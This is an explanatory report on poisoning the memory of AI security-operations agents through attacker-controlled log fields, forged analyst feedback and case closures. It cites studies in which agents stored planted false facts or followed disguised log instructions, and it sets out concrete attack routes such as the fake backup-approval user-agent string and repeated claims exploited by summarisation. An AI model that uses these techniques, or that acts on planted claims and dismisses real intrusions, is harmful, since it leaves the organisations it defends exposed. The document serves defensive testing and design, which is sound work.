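# Poisoned memory and analyst feedback in AI security agents

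## What security agents remember and who can write to it

A security agent uses a language model and tools to investigate security alerts, then gives a verdict or acts on it. Many agents now carry information from one investigation into the next, such as the fact that a certain server scans the network every Sunday, or that an analyst overruled the agent on a similar alert last month. A memory entry is any item that an agent stores in one case and can read in a later one. Poisoning means deliberately causing a system to store or learn something false that serves the attacker. An attacker who poisons a security agent's memory may cause it to dismiss later intrusions as routine, without tampering with it again.

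### From alert to closure

Security agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and handles the alerts. Computers, networks and cloud services send the SOC logs and event records, together called telemetry. Most telemetry goes into one searchable database, the SIEM (security information and event management system), where detection rules check it. Activity that matches a rule triggers an alert, which becomes a case, which many teams call a ticket. A first-line analyst then works out whether the alert points to a real intrusion. The analyst passes the case to a more experienced colleague if an intrusion seems possible, and otherwise closes it. The closure is the recorded outcome, such as true positive, false positive or benign, with any reason given.

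*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises. According to the same paper, a closed alert may get no further review. If malicious activity is recorded as harmless, this false benign closure can therefore stand indefinitely while the attack continues.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports fieldwork on what an agent does inside this routine. Two of the researchers joined a university's SOC as analysts during a study of about fourteen months. In a typical investigation, the analyst checked an outside address against threat intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's network address to a hostname, and then found the person who used it. Analysts spent much of a shift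 copying values between browser tabs and little of it on judgement. The researchers' agent took over these lookups and drafted the report. Analysts still made the decision, but in more than 90% of cases they reused the agent's output in the closing report.

Other agents also make the decision themselves. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes an agent, developed partly at the Chinese technology company Baidu, that closes false positives by itself and leaves the rest for people. Some commercial products also respond to the threat.

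When a security agent draws on earlier cases, a mistaken line in an old closing report becomes evidence in a new investigation. Banstola and colleagues reason that a run that goes wrong only wastes an investigation, because the university's agent had read-only tools. That holds only if the agent starts every case afresh.

### Why teams want agents with memory

The main reason is that the same false alarms keep coming back. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One manager had a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like exfiltration, the theft of data by copying it out of the network, and the model had no information that these were scheduled jobs. An analyst who had tried language models for triage found them too generic for customers'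 particular systems.

Analysts learn this local knowledge on the job and take it with them when they leave. Most analysts in the university SOC were students who stayed for one or two years. The knowledge also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues describe an indicator, such as a hostile address, that analysts once had to escalate but could safely dismiss after the organisation blocked it at the network's edge. Instructions written only at installation cannot reflect such changes.

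The obvious remedy is an agent that continually stores what analysts know. It is hard to say how common such agents are. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that triage drawing on past alerts would be feasible and valuable, but none reported having it. The best evidence of what these agents remember comes from vendors' descriptions of their own products and from research prototypes.

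An example based on the manager's backups applies to every route into memory. A service account (a login for software rather than a person) named svc-backup copies files to the company's own backup servers each night. The transfers set off alerts, and after a few of these the agent stores an entry saying that svc-backup's nightly transfers are approved. That entry is true and saves everyone time. The poisoned version differs only in that it covers nightly transfers to an address outside the company, which an attacker controls. An intruder who has taken over svc-backup can then copy data out every night. The transfers still set off alerts, but the agent investigates, finds an approved job and closes the case as benign.

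### Where the false belief could sit

The simplest kind of memory is facts about hosts and accounts. Dropzone AI, which sells a security agent, describes a store called Context Memory that holds the layout of the network, users' roles and usual access patterns, approved tools and maintenance windows. Analysts, automated discovery and the agent's own investigations can all add to it. When the agent concludes that an alert came from legitimate activity, it stores what set off the alert and what confirmed the activity as legitimate, as facts for later cases. Analysts can review, correct and delete entries, and their feedback takes precedence over patterns that the agent found. But they can review the agent's own entries only after it has stored them, and this happens only if someone opens the store to look.

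A record of past cases works as precedent for new ones. Torq's *Ground Truth* (2026), another vendor's account of its product, describes a component called Recall, which retrieves earlier cases that share an exact identifier with a new alert, such as a file hash or a hostname. Recall uses both the recorded outcome and the analyst's notes. If the outcome is "malicious" but the notes mention a red team exercise (a mock attack by the organisation's own testers), Recall follows the notes. Analysts write to this memory simply by resolving a case and leaving a note, so an analyst who types "approved backup job" into a closing note has written to it, perhaps without realising.

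A lesson is a memory entry, drawn from an analyst's correction, that the agent applies to similar alerts later. Dropzone AI stores the reasons analysts give when they change its agent's conclusions. Microsoft's triage agent and Elastic's pipeline also learn from analysts' decisions.

Suppressions and exclusions are older than language models. A suppression is a rule that hides or automatically closes matching alerts. An exclusion is a condition that stops a detection from firing for a named user, host, file or address. An allowlist is a list of items a system treats as approved. These usually take effect before the agent acts. If an exclusion covers svc-backup and the outside address, the detection doesn't fire and the agent has no alert to investigate.

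General rules can come from consolidation, which condenses records of single cases into rules that the agent applies to new ones. In the system of Chen and colleagues, a language model uses a hundred past alerts of one type, and analysts' decisions on them, to write a "skill", a text document with sections on triage strategy, lessons and edge cases. Intezer's Org Brain is a similar commercial product. People can also write such rules directly. At the university, analysts kept their own versions of the agent's system prompt, the standing text that sets out its workflow, including when to abandon a line of inquiry. Rules apply more widely than facts. For example, "Night-time transfers by backup accounts are routine" would cover svc-backup and every account like it.

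Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can hold the same knowledge in a form nobody can read. Torq sells a component called Reflex, a separate model for each customer that retrains on analysts' decisions. Reflex's verdict shapes the output when its confidence is high. When its confidence is low, the full analysis runs and the case goes to an analyst. This kind of training does not require a language model. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by several cooperating agents, cites an automated system called AACT that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts. If the false belief about svc-backup were held in weights, it would exist only as a tendency to call such alerts harmless, with no entry to find or delete.

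| Store | Who or what can write to it | When the agent reads it | Does a person see the write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about hosts and accounts | Automated discovery, the agent's own investigations, analysts | While investigating an alert to which the fact seems relevant | Analysts see what they add themselves. They can inspect the rest later |
| Past cases | Whoever closes the case, analyst or agent, through the outcome and the notes | At triage, when a new alert shares an identifier with an old case | Yes if an analyst closes the case. An automatic closure may pass unseen |
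| Lessons | Analysts who correct a verdict, and any software that rewords the correction | On later alerts that resemble the corrected one | The analyst sees the correction, though not always the entry that results |
| Suppressions and exclusions | Security engineers and analysts, and automation where the team allows it | Often never, because the rule acts first | Usually, when someone saves the rule. The alerts it removes then drop out of sight |
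| General rules | A model that condenses past closures, or people who edit the agent's prompt | On every alert of the type that the rule covers | Yes for prompt edits. For machine-written rules, only if the team adds a review |
| Model weights | A training run on analysts' decisions | On every alert that goes to the trained model | People see the decisions, but cannot read the change in the weights |

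Attackers seldom have direct access to any of these stores, but they can influence the telemetry, for instance through the names of files and machines or how often an alert recurs. Discovery tools, agents and analysts all work from that telemetry, so any of them may record the attacker's version of events. Labelling errors, meaning wrong closures or corrections made without intent to deceive, get in the same way and can leave entries that look just like poisoned ones.

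### How poisoning differs from a hidden instruction

In prompt injection, the better-known attack on language models, an attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an attacker might put an instruction to close the case in a file name. If this works, the agent wrongly closes one case. An agent without memory doesn't carry the instruction over to later alerts, so the attacker has to plant the text again, and each attempt leaves it in the evidence, where an analyst may notice it.

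A poisoned entry has to enter the agent's memory only once. The agent then applies the false information to each new case, even if the telemetry in that case contains nothing designed to deceive it. The later svc-backup alerts would show only a transfer, and the agent would dismiss them because of the entry in its memory. The entry can also surface in unrelated cases. For example, while investigating another account, the agent might search its memory for trusted outside addresses and retrieve the attacker's.

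Microsoft draws the same contrast in an account of how it protects memory in its 365 products. Without memory, an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt, but with memory the attack can unfold over time. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, which have no effect at first. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers them, the assistant updates its memory with the attacker's content, and the attacker starts to receive changes to the user's schedule. Microsoft adds that memory events usually happen apart from the user's interactions. This weakens the common safeguard of having a person approve an agent's actions, since the person is often not there when the agent writes to memory.

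Prompt injection is one way to poison an agent's memory, so attackers can combine the two. But a false memory doesn't have to contain an instruction. "Transfers by svc-backup to this address are approved" is phrased as a statement of fact, so a filter that looks for commands to the model will probably miss it.

The security field now has a standard name for this problem, Memory & Context Poisoning. It is the sixth entry (ASI06) in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025 by OWASP (2025), a foundation known for its lists of software security risks. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) highlight that the poisoning changes behaviour long after the initial interaction.

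But the name covers more than lasting memory. "Context" is all the text the model is given, including the conversation so far. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a companion guide to threats, likewise counts corrupting short-term memory as memory poisoning, alongside false information that carries over between sessions. The non-profit MITRE separates the two more sharply in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* has one variant for a single conversation thread and another for memory. MITRE's *Memory* defines the memory variant by changes that persist into future sessions. The lasting kind is the one that matters for an agent that learns from its cases.

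OWASP's threat guide includes a scenario very close to svc-backup, in which an attacker gradually alters a security system's memory until the system classes malicious activity as normal and attacks go undetected. The scenario is hypothetical and only one sentence long. A demonstrated case involves a different kind of agent. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copies a code repository, the agent detects missing packages and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. The malicious payload then reaches the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it affects other projects and survives a reboot. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, which closed the path Cisco had found.

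A person did approve a step in that sequence, but they approved an installation, not the memory write that came with it. MemoryTrap also depended on the developer installing something malicious. Planting a false fact about svc-backup would not require a malicious installation if the agent draws its facts from telemetry.

### What the attacker wants from the agent

An attacker who poisons an agent's memory usually wants the agent either to dismiss real attacks, as in the svc-backup example, or to block harmless activity. If the agent can disable accounts, a false entry that marks svc-backup as compromised could lead it to disable that account, which would stop the company's backups.

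Most of what follows is about agents dismissing real attacks, because that failure is harder to notice. When an agent wrongly blocks something, a job fails or a website stops loading, and somebody complains. Practitioners disagree about how much harm wrongful blocking does. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that accidentally locking an account does little harm, since an administrator can unlock it the next day, while a SOC manager worried about an agent cutting off a critical server or a legitimate partner's domain. They disagreed much less about missed attacks. A majority wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people, which is hard to reconcile with memory meant mainly to eliminate false positives.

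Chen and colleagues call the asymmetry between missed threats and false positives fundamental. A missed threat leaves an intrusion that nobody is handling, while a false positive that stays open waits in the queue for a person to review. The argument is sound for an agent like theirs, which can only dismiss or escalate alerts. It weakens as agents gain the power to act on their verdicts, because an agent may then respond to a false positive by taking a server offline before anyone has reviewed the alert.

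## Testing whether attacker-written logs can become stored facts

A log entry for a web request contains the time and the address the connection came from, which the server supplies, and the requested page and user-agent string, which the visitor's software supplies. The user-agent string is a line of text in which a browser identifies itself, but a visitor can put anything in it, and the server records it as sent.

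Outsiders write many other fields too. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the domain names in lookup requests and the usernames tried on a login page, since a failed login leaves the attempted name in the log. Applications often copy the input that caused an error into the error message. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that any ordinary user who can make an application fail can therefore place text in its log. Outsiders control even more of an email, because the sender writes the subject, body and attachment names.

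Cloud storage has the same weakness. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, note that attackers choose the names of the files they store and the parameters of their requests, and that cloud providers record both verbatim. They separate telemetry fields that the provider derives itself, such as the identity behind a request, from fields that the client supplies. Their investigation agent groups events only by provider-derived fields, but it does not yet shorten, escape or delimit client-supplied text before the model reads it. They consider these protections necessary before production use.

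### From a log field to a wrong verdict

Suppose an attacker has learned of the company's svc-backup account. Before breaking in, they send requests to a public web server. They word the user-agent string like a label from backup software and use it to claim that svc-backup's copies to a certain outside address are part of an approved contract. The requests trigger a scanning alert, and the agent correctly closes the case as a harmless scan.

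The string can still cause a wrong verdict weeks later, but only if it gets through three stages. At the write stage, the agent or its memory software stores the claim. At the retrieval stage, a memory search returns that entry during a later case, such as the first alert about a transfer to the attacker's address. At the use stage, the entry changes the verdict and the agent closes the alert as benign.

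In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define success at the write stage by meaning rather than wording, because many memory systems summarise text before storing it. They also found that the stages interfere with each other, so a high success rate at one stage is weak evidence about the whole attack. Averaged over four attacks and four memory systems, later searches found 93.1% of malicious texts placed directly in the store, but only 77.9% after the memory software had rewritten them. Wording a text so that later searches would find it also reduced the share that reached memory from 59.4% to 47.3%.

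Rewriting probably protects security data less than it protects ordinary conversation. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the tendency of language models to keep names unchanged when they reword a text. Alerts consist largely of names, such as hosts, accounts and addresses. The parts of the svc-backup claim that matter to the attacker, the account and the address, are also the most likely to survive rewriting.

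An agent can turn a false claim into a true record by acting on it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a help-desk agent investigates a failed login by a user called Bob. The agent reads a support log entry, sent from an outside address, which claims that Bob is a verified administrator. It grants Bob administrator rights and then stores the fact that he has them. The stored fact is accurate by then, so anyone who checked it against the list of administrators would find it correct.

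### Instructions and plausible false facts

The svc-backup label states a false fact and gives no instruction, so a prompt-injection filter may well miss it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on attacks against agent memory. The most accurate, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that carried a recognisable sign, such as a command to store something, but 43% of those that read like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. The least effective, DataFilter, caught 29% of the first kind and 11% of the second, and flagged more than half of the harmless texts. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection of the second kind from 18% to 47%.

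Log formatting can hide instructions as well. Shah tested commercial filters on 32 malicious log entries. Microsoft's filter detected one and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log. Timestamps, error levels and references to invented runbooks (written procedures for operations staff) made the commands look like normal operational content.

### Tests on models that read hostile logs

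Pandey and Bhujang ran the experiment closest to SOC work. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the role of a SOC analyst. They tested all 48 combinations of four kinds of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks (classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response). For each combination, they used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious. In every malicious entry, they added the attacker's text to one field that an outsider controls.

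Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as benign, but it called 68% of the attacks benign when the added text was disguised as a note from SOC staff. Labelling each field as untrusted data cut that rate to 15%, but it rose to 33% when the model was also restricted to a fixed set of answers.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a forged verdict, succeeded in 96% of cases without defences and in 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. The undefended summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but almost never called it benign outright. An agent with memory often keeps a summary of a case, so a team that checks only the verdicts could miss a correctly labelled case whose stored summary is wrong.

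Shah tested eight models as debugging agents, which read cloud logs to find and fix faults. When the agents had permission to act, the share of trials in which they ran the attacker's command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling them to investigate without fixing anything brought every model except Llama to 2% or below. That instruction works well against unwanted commands, but it doesn't stop an agent from believing what it reads. One model, Devstral 2, justified running a command by saying it was documented in the log as the solution. An agent that only takes notes could defer to the log in the same way.

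*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that run IT operations. Attackers sent crafted requests that left misleading telemetry, and the agents then compromised their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to the structure of each record blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. None of these three experiments measured whether an agent would store the text and treat it as fact in a later case.

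### Tests on agents with lasting memory

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench around the ways in which text enters an agent's memory. They identify four:

- **Explicit instruction:** the text tells the agent to store something, and it does.
- **Standing policy:** the agent's system prompt tells it to save relevant information, and the agent judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction:** the agent summarises a session when the session ends or grows too long, and keeps the summary.
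- **Experience to procedure:** the agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source made a statement. Two are in the prompts. The criteria for what to store are vague, and the summarising prompts don't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The other five are in the surrounding software. It stores entries without checking them, mixes all sources in one context, lets outsiders trigger compaction by sending long texts, and saves new skills without inspecting them. Some agents also refine their own skills and treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a poisoned skill becomes more established with use.

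Dash and colleagues ran the 3,240 attack cases in MPBench on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Of the stored entries, 17% influenced a later session on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. They call this figure a retrieval rate, but it measures changed behaviour, so it covers both retrieval and use. Hermes's rates are higher largely because it saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to search.

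The gap between OpenClaw and Hermes was widest for plausible false facts. OpenClaw stored 8.3% of them, and 5.9% of those had an effect later, so about 0.5% of attempts succeeded overall. Hermes stored 64.5%, and 42.1% of those had an effect later, so about 27% succeeded. When attackers repeated a claim across several inputs, compaction treated it as important, and Hermes stored it in 85% of cases. An outsider can easily repeat a string across thousands of web requests.

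In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid attacks in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to plant false memories that lie dormant until a related conversation. They tested six models. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it stored false preferences and beliefs about a user in up to 99.8% of attempts with attack text that another model had refined over many rounds. A simpler attack, a fake user review, succeeded in 4.2% of attempts under otherwise the same conditions. When separate software managed the memory and the planted memory concerned actions, the refined text succeeded in 46.5% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 5.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

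Pulipaka and colleagues then measured retrieval and use separately. The memory software retrieved the planted memory in 90% to 98% of cases when the later request was related to it, and in 3% to 18% when the request was unrelated. When a model had a related planted memory in its context, the memory influenced its actions in 60% to 89% of agent tasks. A security agent's memory searches are mostly related to what it has stored, so the low rates for unrelated requests are not very reassuring. For example, the next alert about svc-backup will share an account name with the false entry.

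In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked office assistants through the incoming emails and calendar invitations that their tools returned. Their main tests used descriptive texts, which state false facts or make polite requests. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after each agent had built up a memory of a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98% of the attacks, and about 60% later took effect. Most designs saved whatever arrived, but the two that transform content before storing it, Mem0 and ExpeL, sometimes lost the attacker's claim.

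A week of memory is still short. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems on the newer model GPT-5.6-Luna, including versions filled in advance with about 50 earlier conversations. Four of the five stored nearly every attack, whether or not the memory had been filled in advance. In the filled memories, where the planted text competed with ordinary entries, it changed behaviour in at most 5.3% of later tasks. That rate can understate the risk, because one entry can affect many tasks. In the worst system, 45% of test runs contained at least one later task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues also saw poisoned text spread when agents acted on it and then stored records of what they had done.

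*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 attacks through 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the full attack chain led to a harmful consequence in 50.3%.

| Test | System | Reads logs? | Lasting memory? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | One model as SOC analyst | Yes, synthetic | No | Up to 68% of attacks classified as benign |
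| Shah | Eight models as cloud debugging agents | Yes | No | 0% to 86% ran the attacker's command |
| Dash and colleagues | Two general agents | No | Yes | 34% and 67% stored; 17% and 65% of those took effect |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models as general assistants | No | Yes | Up to 99.8% stored |
| Torres and colleagues | Office assistants, five memory designs | No | Yes | About 98% stored, about 60% took effect |
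| Yang and colleagues | General agents, five memory systems | No | Yes | At most 5.3% of later tasks affected when memory was full |
| Chen, Xie and colleagues | General agents, 24 combinations | No | Yes | 50.3% succeeded from start to finish |

None of these researchers tested a security agent with lasting memory, so the risk to one has to be inferred from two findings: text in logs can sway a model's judgement of an attack, and agents with memory often store what outsiders write. It would be surprising if both problems disappeared in a security agent with memory, but the percentages should not carry over directly. A security agent may have instructions to distrust log content, and it can check a claim against other telemetry. Its write rate also depends on what its designers let it save, which differs greatly between products. Getting a figure for a particular agent therefore requires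 testing that agent.

### A test with marked strings

A team can measure the three stages by planting harmless, recognisable strings in its own telemetry and following what happens to them.

1. List the fields that an outsider can write, including those in web, login, DNS, storage and email records.
2. Prepare the strings. Each contains a unique invented name and a harmless false statement about it, for example that an invented host belongs to a maintenance scheme. Names shaped like hostnames work well, because memory software tends to preserve names. Most strings should state facts, some should ask the agent to remember something, and a few should contain only the name, for comparison.
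3. Make an isolated copy of the agent and its current memory. Send the strings to it by the normal route, so that the usual software shortens and reformats them.
4. Let the agent triage the resulting alerts, and wait for any background summarising to finish. Then compare the memory with its earlier state, looking for the invented names and for reworded versions of the statements. Each string that left its claim in memory counts as a write.
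5. Open new cases that involve the invented names and that the agent ought to escalate, such as a simulated transfer to an address the team owns. The original strings must not appear in them. Each planted entry that the memory passes to the model counts as a retrieval.
6. Run the same cases again with the planted entries removed. If the verdict changes only when an entry is present, that counts as a use. Repeat each case several times, because a model's answers vary, and compare the written summaries too.

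A team should inspect the memory itself to see what was written, as Chen, Xie and colleagues did, because the agent's own account of what it saved is poor evidence. The check should cover every store the agent can write to, including closing notes and proposed suppressions. If the test has to run on the live system, the team needs good audit logs for the memory so that it can find and delete every planted entry afterwards.

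Suppose a team plants 200 strings. The agent stores 60 of them and retrieves 24 in later cases, and 9 verdicts change. The write rate is 60/200, or 30%. The retrieval rate is 24/60, or 40%, and the use rate is 9/24, or 37.5%. The overall rate is the product of the three, 9/200, or 4.5%.

An attacker can send more strings with almost no effort. At the overall rate of 4.5%, 50 strings would give about a 90% chance of at least one wrong verdict if each attempt succeeded independently (1 − 0.955⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90). The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because similar strings tend to fail for the same reason. The 36 stored entries that no case retrieved could still cause harm if a different alert retrieves them later.

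Separate rates also help the team decide what to fix. If 40 of the 60 stored strings came from email subjects, the simplest fix is to stop the agent from saving anything based on that field. Relying on a low retrieval rate is less dependable, because the rate can change whenever someone adjusts the search or clears out old entries. A low use rate may change with the next model, so the team should repeat the test after any of these changes.

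Small samples limit how much the team can conclude. With 9 changes among 24 retrieved entries, the true use rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 57%. If the team plants only 20 strings in a field and the agent stores none, the true write rate for that field could still be as high as 14%.

### Scoring an entry before the agent stores it

One way to lower the write rate is to check each proposed entry before it reaches memory. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) proposes a system that accepts an entry, holds it for human review or quarantines it. In the paper's example, an outsider asks a SOC agent to remember that traffic from a certain address belongs to an approved red team exercise, and to suppress future alerts about that traffic.

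MemSentry works through nine steps, which cover the source, the content and the possible damage, and combines the results in a risk score:

R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30C + 0.20A + 0.15D + 0.10S

T is trust in the source: 0 for an unverified outsider, 1 for a verified insider and 0.5 for cases in between. C is a text classifier's estimate of the content's risk. For example, the rule-based version gives an ordinary operational fact 0.10 and a false claim of authority 0.90. A measures how far the request affects systems that its author has no right to use. D reflects the expected loss of security, and S is the share of the company's systems that the entry could affect, including those that depend on the ones it names. MemSentry quarantines an entry if R reaches 0.70. It accepts an entry only if R is 0.30 or less and the entry meets several other conditions, such as belonging to a harmless category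 of content.

However, a separate rule quarantines everything from outsiders whose identity the system has not verified, regardless of the score. This rule would quarantine the red team request, but also a correct and useful notice.

Roy and Basu had GPT-4 generate 1,000 scenarios, used 700 to train four classifiers and tested them on the remaining 300. The best classifier reached 91.7% accuracy. All four caught every attack from outside because the quarantine rule guarantees it without reading the text, so the rule accounts for much of that accuracy. The best classifier's 25 errors were all among the 90 requests that should have gone to a person for review. Judging from the published scores, MemSentry accepted 11 of the 25 and quarantined the other 14.

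Verified insiders present the opposite problem, because the score can never quarantine their requests. Their T is 1, which makes the first term of the score zero. D is also zero, because its formula multiplies the expected damage by 1 − T. The remaining weights add up to only 0.60, which is below the quarantine threshold. Roy and Basu intend this, and want dangerous requests from insiders to go to human review. But an attacker who has taken over an analyst's account then only has to get past the reviewer, or word the request so that it isn't sent for review.

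The classifiers are weakest at telling apart requests with similar wording. Roy and Basu wrote ten pairs of nearly identical requests that called for different decisions. In one pair, an engineer asks the agent to remember a new rating of how critical a server is, once with the owner's approval attached and once without. No classifier got both requests right in more than three pairs, and the one with the best overall accuracy didn't get both right in any pair.

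Torres and colleagues' defence has three levels of strictness, and they report that it greatly reduces the success of their attack. At the middle level, a model scores the type and origin of each entry, and the software multiplies the type score by distrust of the origin to get a danger score. Instructions have a type score of 1 and facts have 0, so any entry that the model classes as a fact gets a danger score of zero, even if its origin is unknown. If the model also considers the fact essential for future work, the software admits it even with no trust in the source. The svc-backup label could be admitted this way. The strictest level adds a direct check on whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour.

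### Who counts as the source

A rule that quarantines content from all unverified outsiders suits an assistant that takes instructions from staff and occasionally reads an outside message. A security agent reads outside content all day and usually writes the memory entries itself, so the rule's effect depends on whether the system treats the agent or the outside source as the author.

If the system treats the agent, an authenticated internal service, as the author, the claim about svc-backup gets full trust. MemSentry's formula would score it close to zero as an ordinary operational fact and accept it unless it concerned a critical system. If the system treats whoever wrote the underlying text as the author, it quarantines every entry that draws on a user-agent string, a file name or an email. In a SOC with 20,000 alerts a day, an agent that proposed one entry per hundred alerts could send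 200 entries a day to quarantine. Analysts would either ignore them or approve them without much thought.

A better approach is to assign trust field by field, using Manivannan and Alharthi's division. The agent could store facts that rest only on provider-derived fields, such as which account sent data where and when. Anything that depends on client-supplied text would need confirmation from another source. This keeps much of memory's usefulness and blocks the false label in the user-agent string.

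It doesn't block an intruder who already controls svc-backup. The intruder's transfers produce genuine provider-derived records, and a series of uneventful nights could make the destination look normal. Those records can show that svc-backup sends data to an address every night, but not that anyone approved the transfers. To confirm approval, the agent needs evidence that the intruder can't write, such as a change request from the account's owner.

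## Checking how analyst feedback and case closures are learned

An analyst's decision is harder for an intruder to forge than a log field, and agents that learn from feedback give it a lot of weight. An analyst who overrules the agent about svc-backup usually knows something that isn't in the telemetry. But the agent sees only which account submitted the feedback. It can't tell whether the person using it was honest, or whether someone had misled them.

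### What the agent can infer

The least informative feedback is a click without a reason, such as a thumbs-up or a closure code alone. It tells the agent that somebody considered one alert harmless, but the agent has to infer why. An alert about svc-backup includes an account, a destination, a time and the program that made the transfer. Any one of these four, or any combination, could have made the transfer acceptable, which leaves 15 possible explanations. If the agent settles on the account alone, it will treat that account's transfers to any address as routine.

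A written reason helps the agent decide which later alerts the feedback applies to. Stellar Cyber, which sells a SOC platform, ranks feedback in tiers, with a click on "False Positive" in the lowest. Its example of the fourth tier is a note that an alert was false because PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, was installing patches automatically on that host. With that note, the agent can check whether a later alert involves the same program, purpose and host, but it still has to decide whether the reason applies to other hosts.

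An analyst who deliberately saves a lesson answers that question too, because the lesson states a condition for later alerts. One false lesson may be enough to get an attack dismissed, but its author is named and others can dispute its claim. A false click has less effect and is harder to spot. An attacker may need several, though not many if the detection rule seldom fires, because one false closure is 25% of the rule's record when there are four closures and only 2% when there are 50.

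| Feedback | What the agent can infer | What an attacker needs | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare click or closure code | Somebody judged this alert harmless or malicious | Usually several false closures, fewer if the rule seldom fires | The original alert |
| Written reason | Why the person judged this alert that way | One plausible explanation | Whether the explanation is true |
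| Saved lesson | A condition to apply to later alerts | One saved lesson | The condition, its author and the alerts it would affect |

### How feedback can be false

An intruder who has stolen an analyst's account can give all three kinds of feedback in that analyst's name. The theft may leave signs, such as a sign-in from an unusual place or feedback on cases the analyst never opened. An insider leaves no such signs and knows which explanations colleagues will accept. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both, unless the attacker controls two accounts.

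Approval helps less when the analyst is honest but deceived. Suppose an analyst investigating svc-backup finds a claim about an approved contract in the attacker's user-agent string, believes it, and closes the case with the note "transfer to approved backup provider". Because the claim is now in an analyst's words, software that treats client-supplied fields as untrusted will no longer treat the claim that way, and a second analyst who reads the same case may believe it too. The reviewer has to look for evidence outside the case, such as the contract itself.

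The user whose report starts a case can also influence what the agent learns. Microsoft's triage agent examines emails that employees report as suspicious. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025) reports Microsoft's estimate that 90% of emails reported as phishing are harmless. An analyst therefore has good reason to expect a false alarm.

An attacker could exploit analyst feedback by sending an email that looks like phishing but links to a harmless document, then reporting it from an employee's account they control. If the agent calls it phishing, an analyst investigates, finds nothing wrong and corrects the verdict. The analyst might also teach the agent that document-sharing emails from that domain are legitimate, which extends a correct verdict on one email to others that nobody has examined. The attacker's next email can then link to malware.

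SOC staff are aware of the general danger. Thurner and colleagues left data poisoning and prompt injection out of the list of risks they showed practitioners, but the practitioners kept bringing them up.

### How Microsoft's agent turns a correction into a lesson

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an extension of its earlier Phishing Triage Agent, handles some email, cloud and identity alerts. Analysts can teach it only about email. It closes alerts it considers false alarms and leaves suspected phishing open for a person. Microsoft's documentation from May 2026 describes what happens when an analyst disagrees:

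1. The analyst changes the classification to phishing or not malicious.
2. The analyst writes a reason. By default, the software keeps this only as an audit record.
3. The analyst selects an option to teach the agent with this feedback.
4. The analyst asks for an evaluation. The agent turns the reason into a lesson and shows a preview.
5. The software checks that the feedback is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback on a similar one.
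6. The analyst saves the lesson in the agent's memory. The agent uses it as supporting evidence when similar alerts arrive.

Analysts can give the agent feedback only once per alert. A feedback page lists the original reason, the resulting lesson, the change in classification, the author and the date, and shows whether the lesson is in use.

Recording an analyst's reason separately from teaching the agent is a good design, because the analyst can explain a decision without changing later ones. The preview also catches lessons that distort what the analyst meant. But neither the preview nor the checks establish whether the reason is true. Microsoft advises analysts to be specific and decisive, and one of its recommended examples restricts file-sharing emails to a single named provider. An attacker could follow the same advice and name their own domain as the provider.

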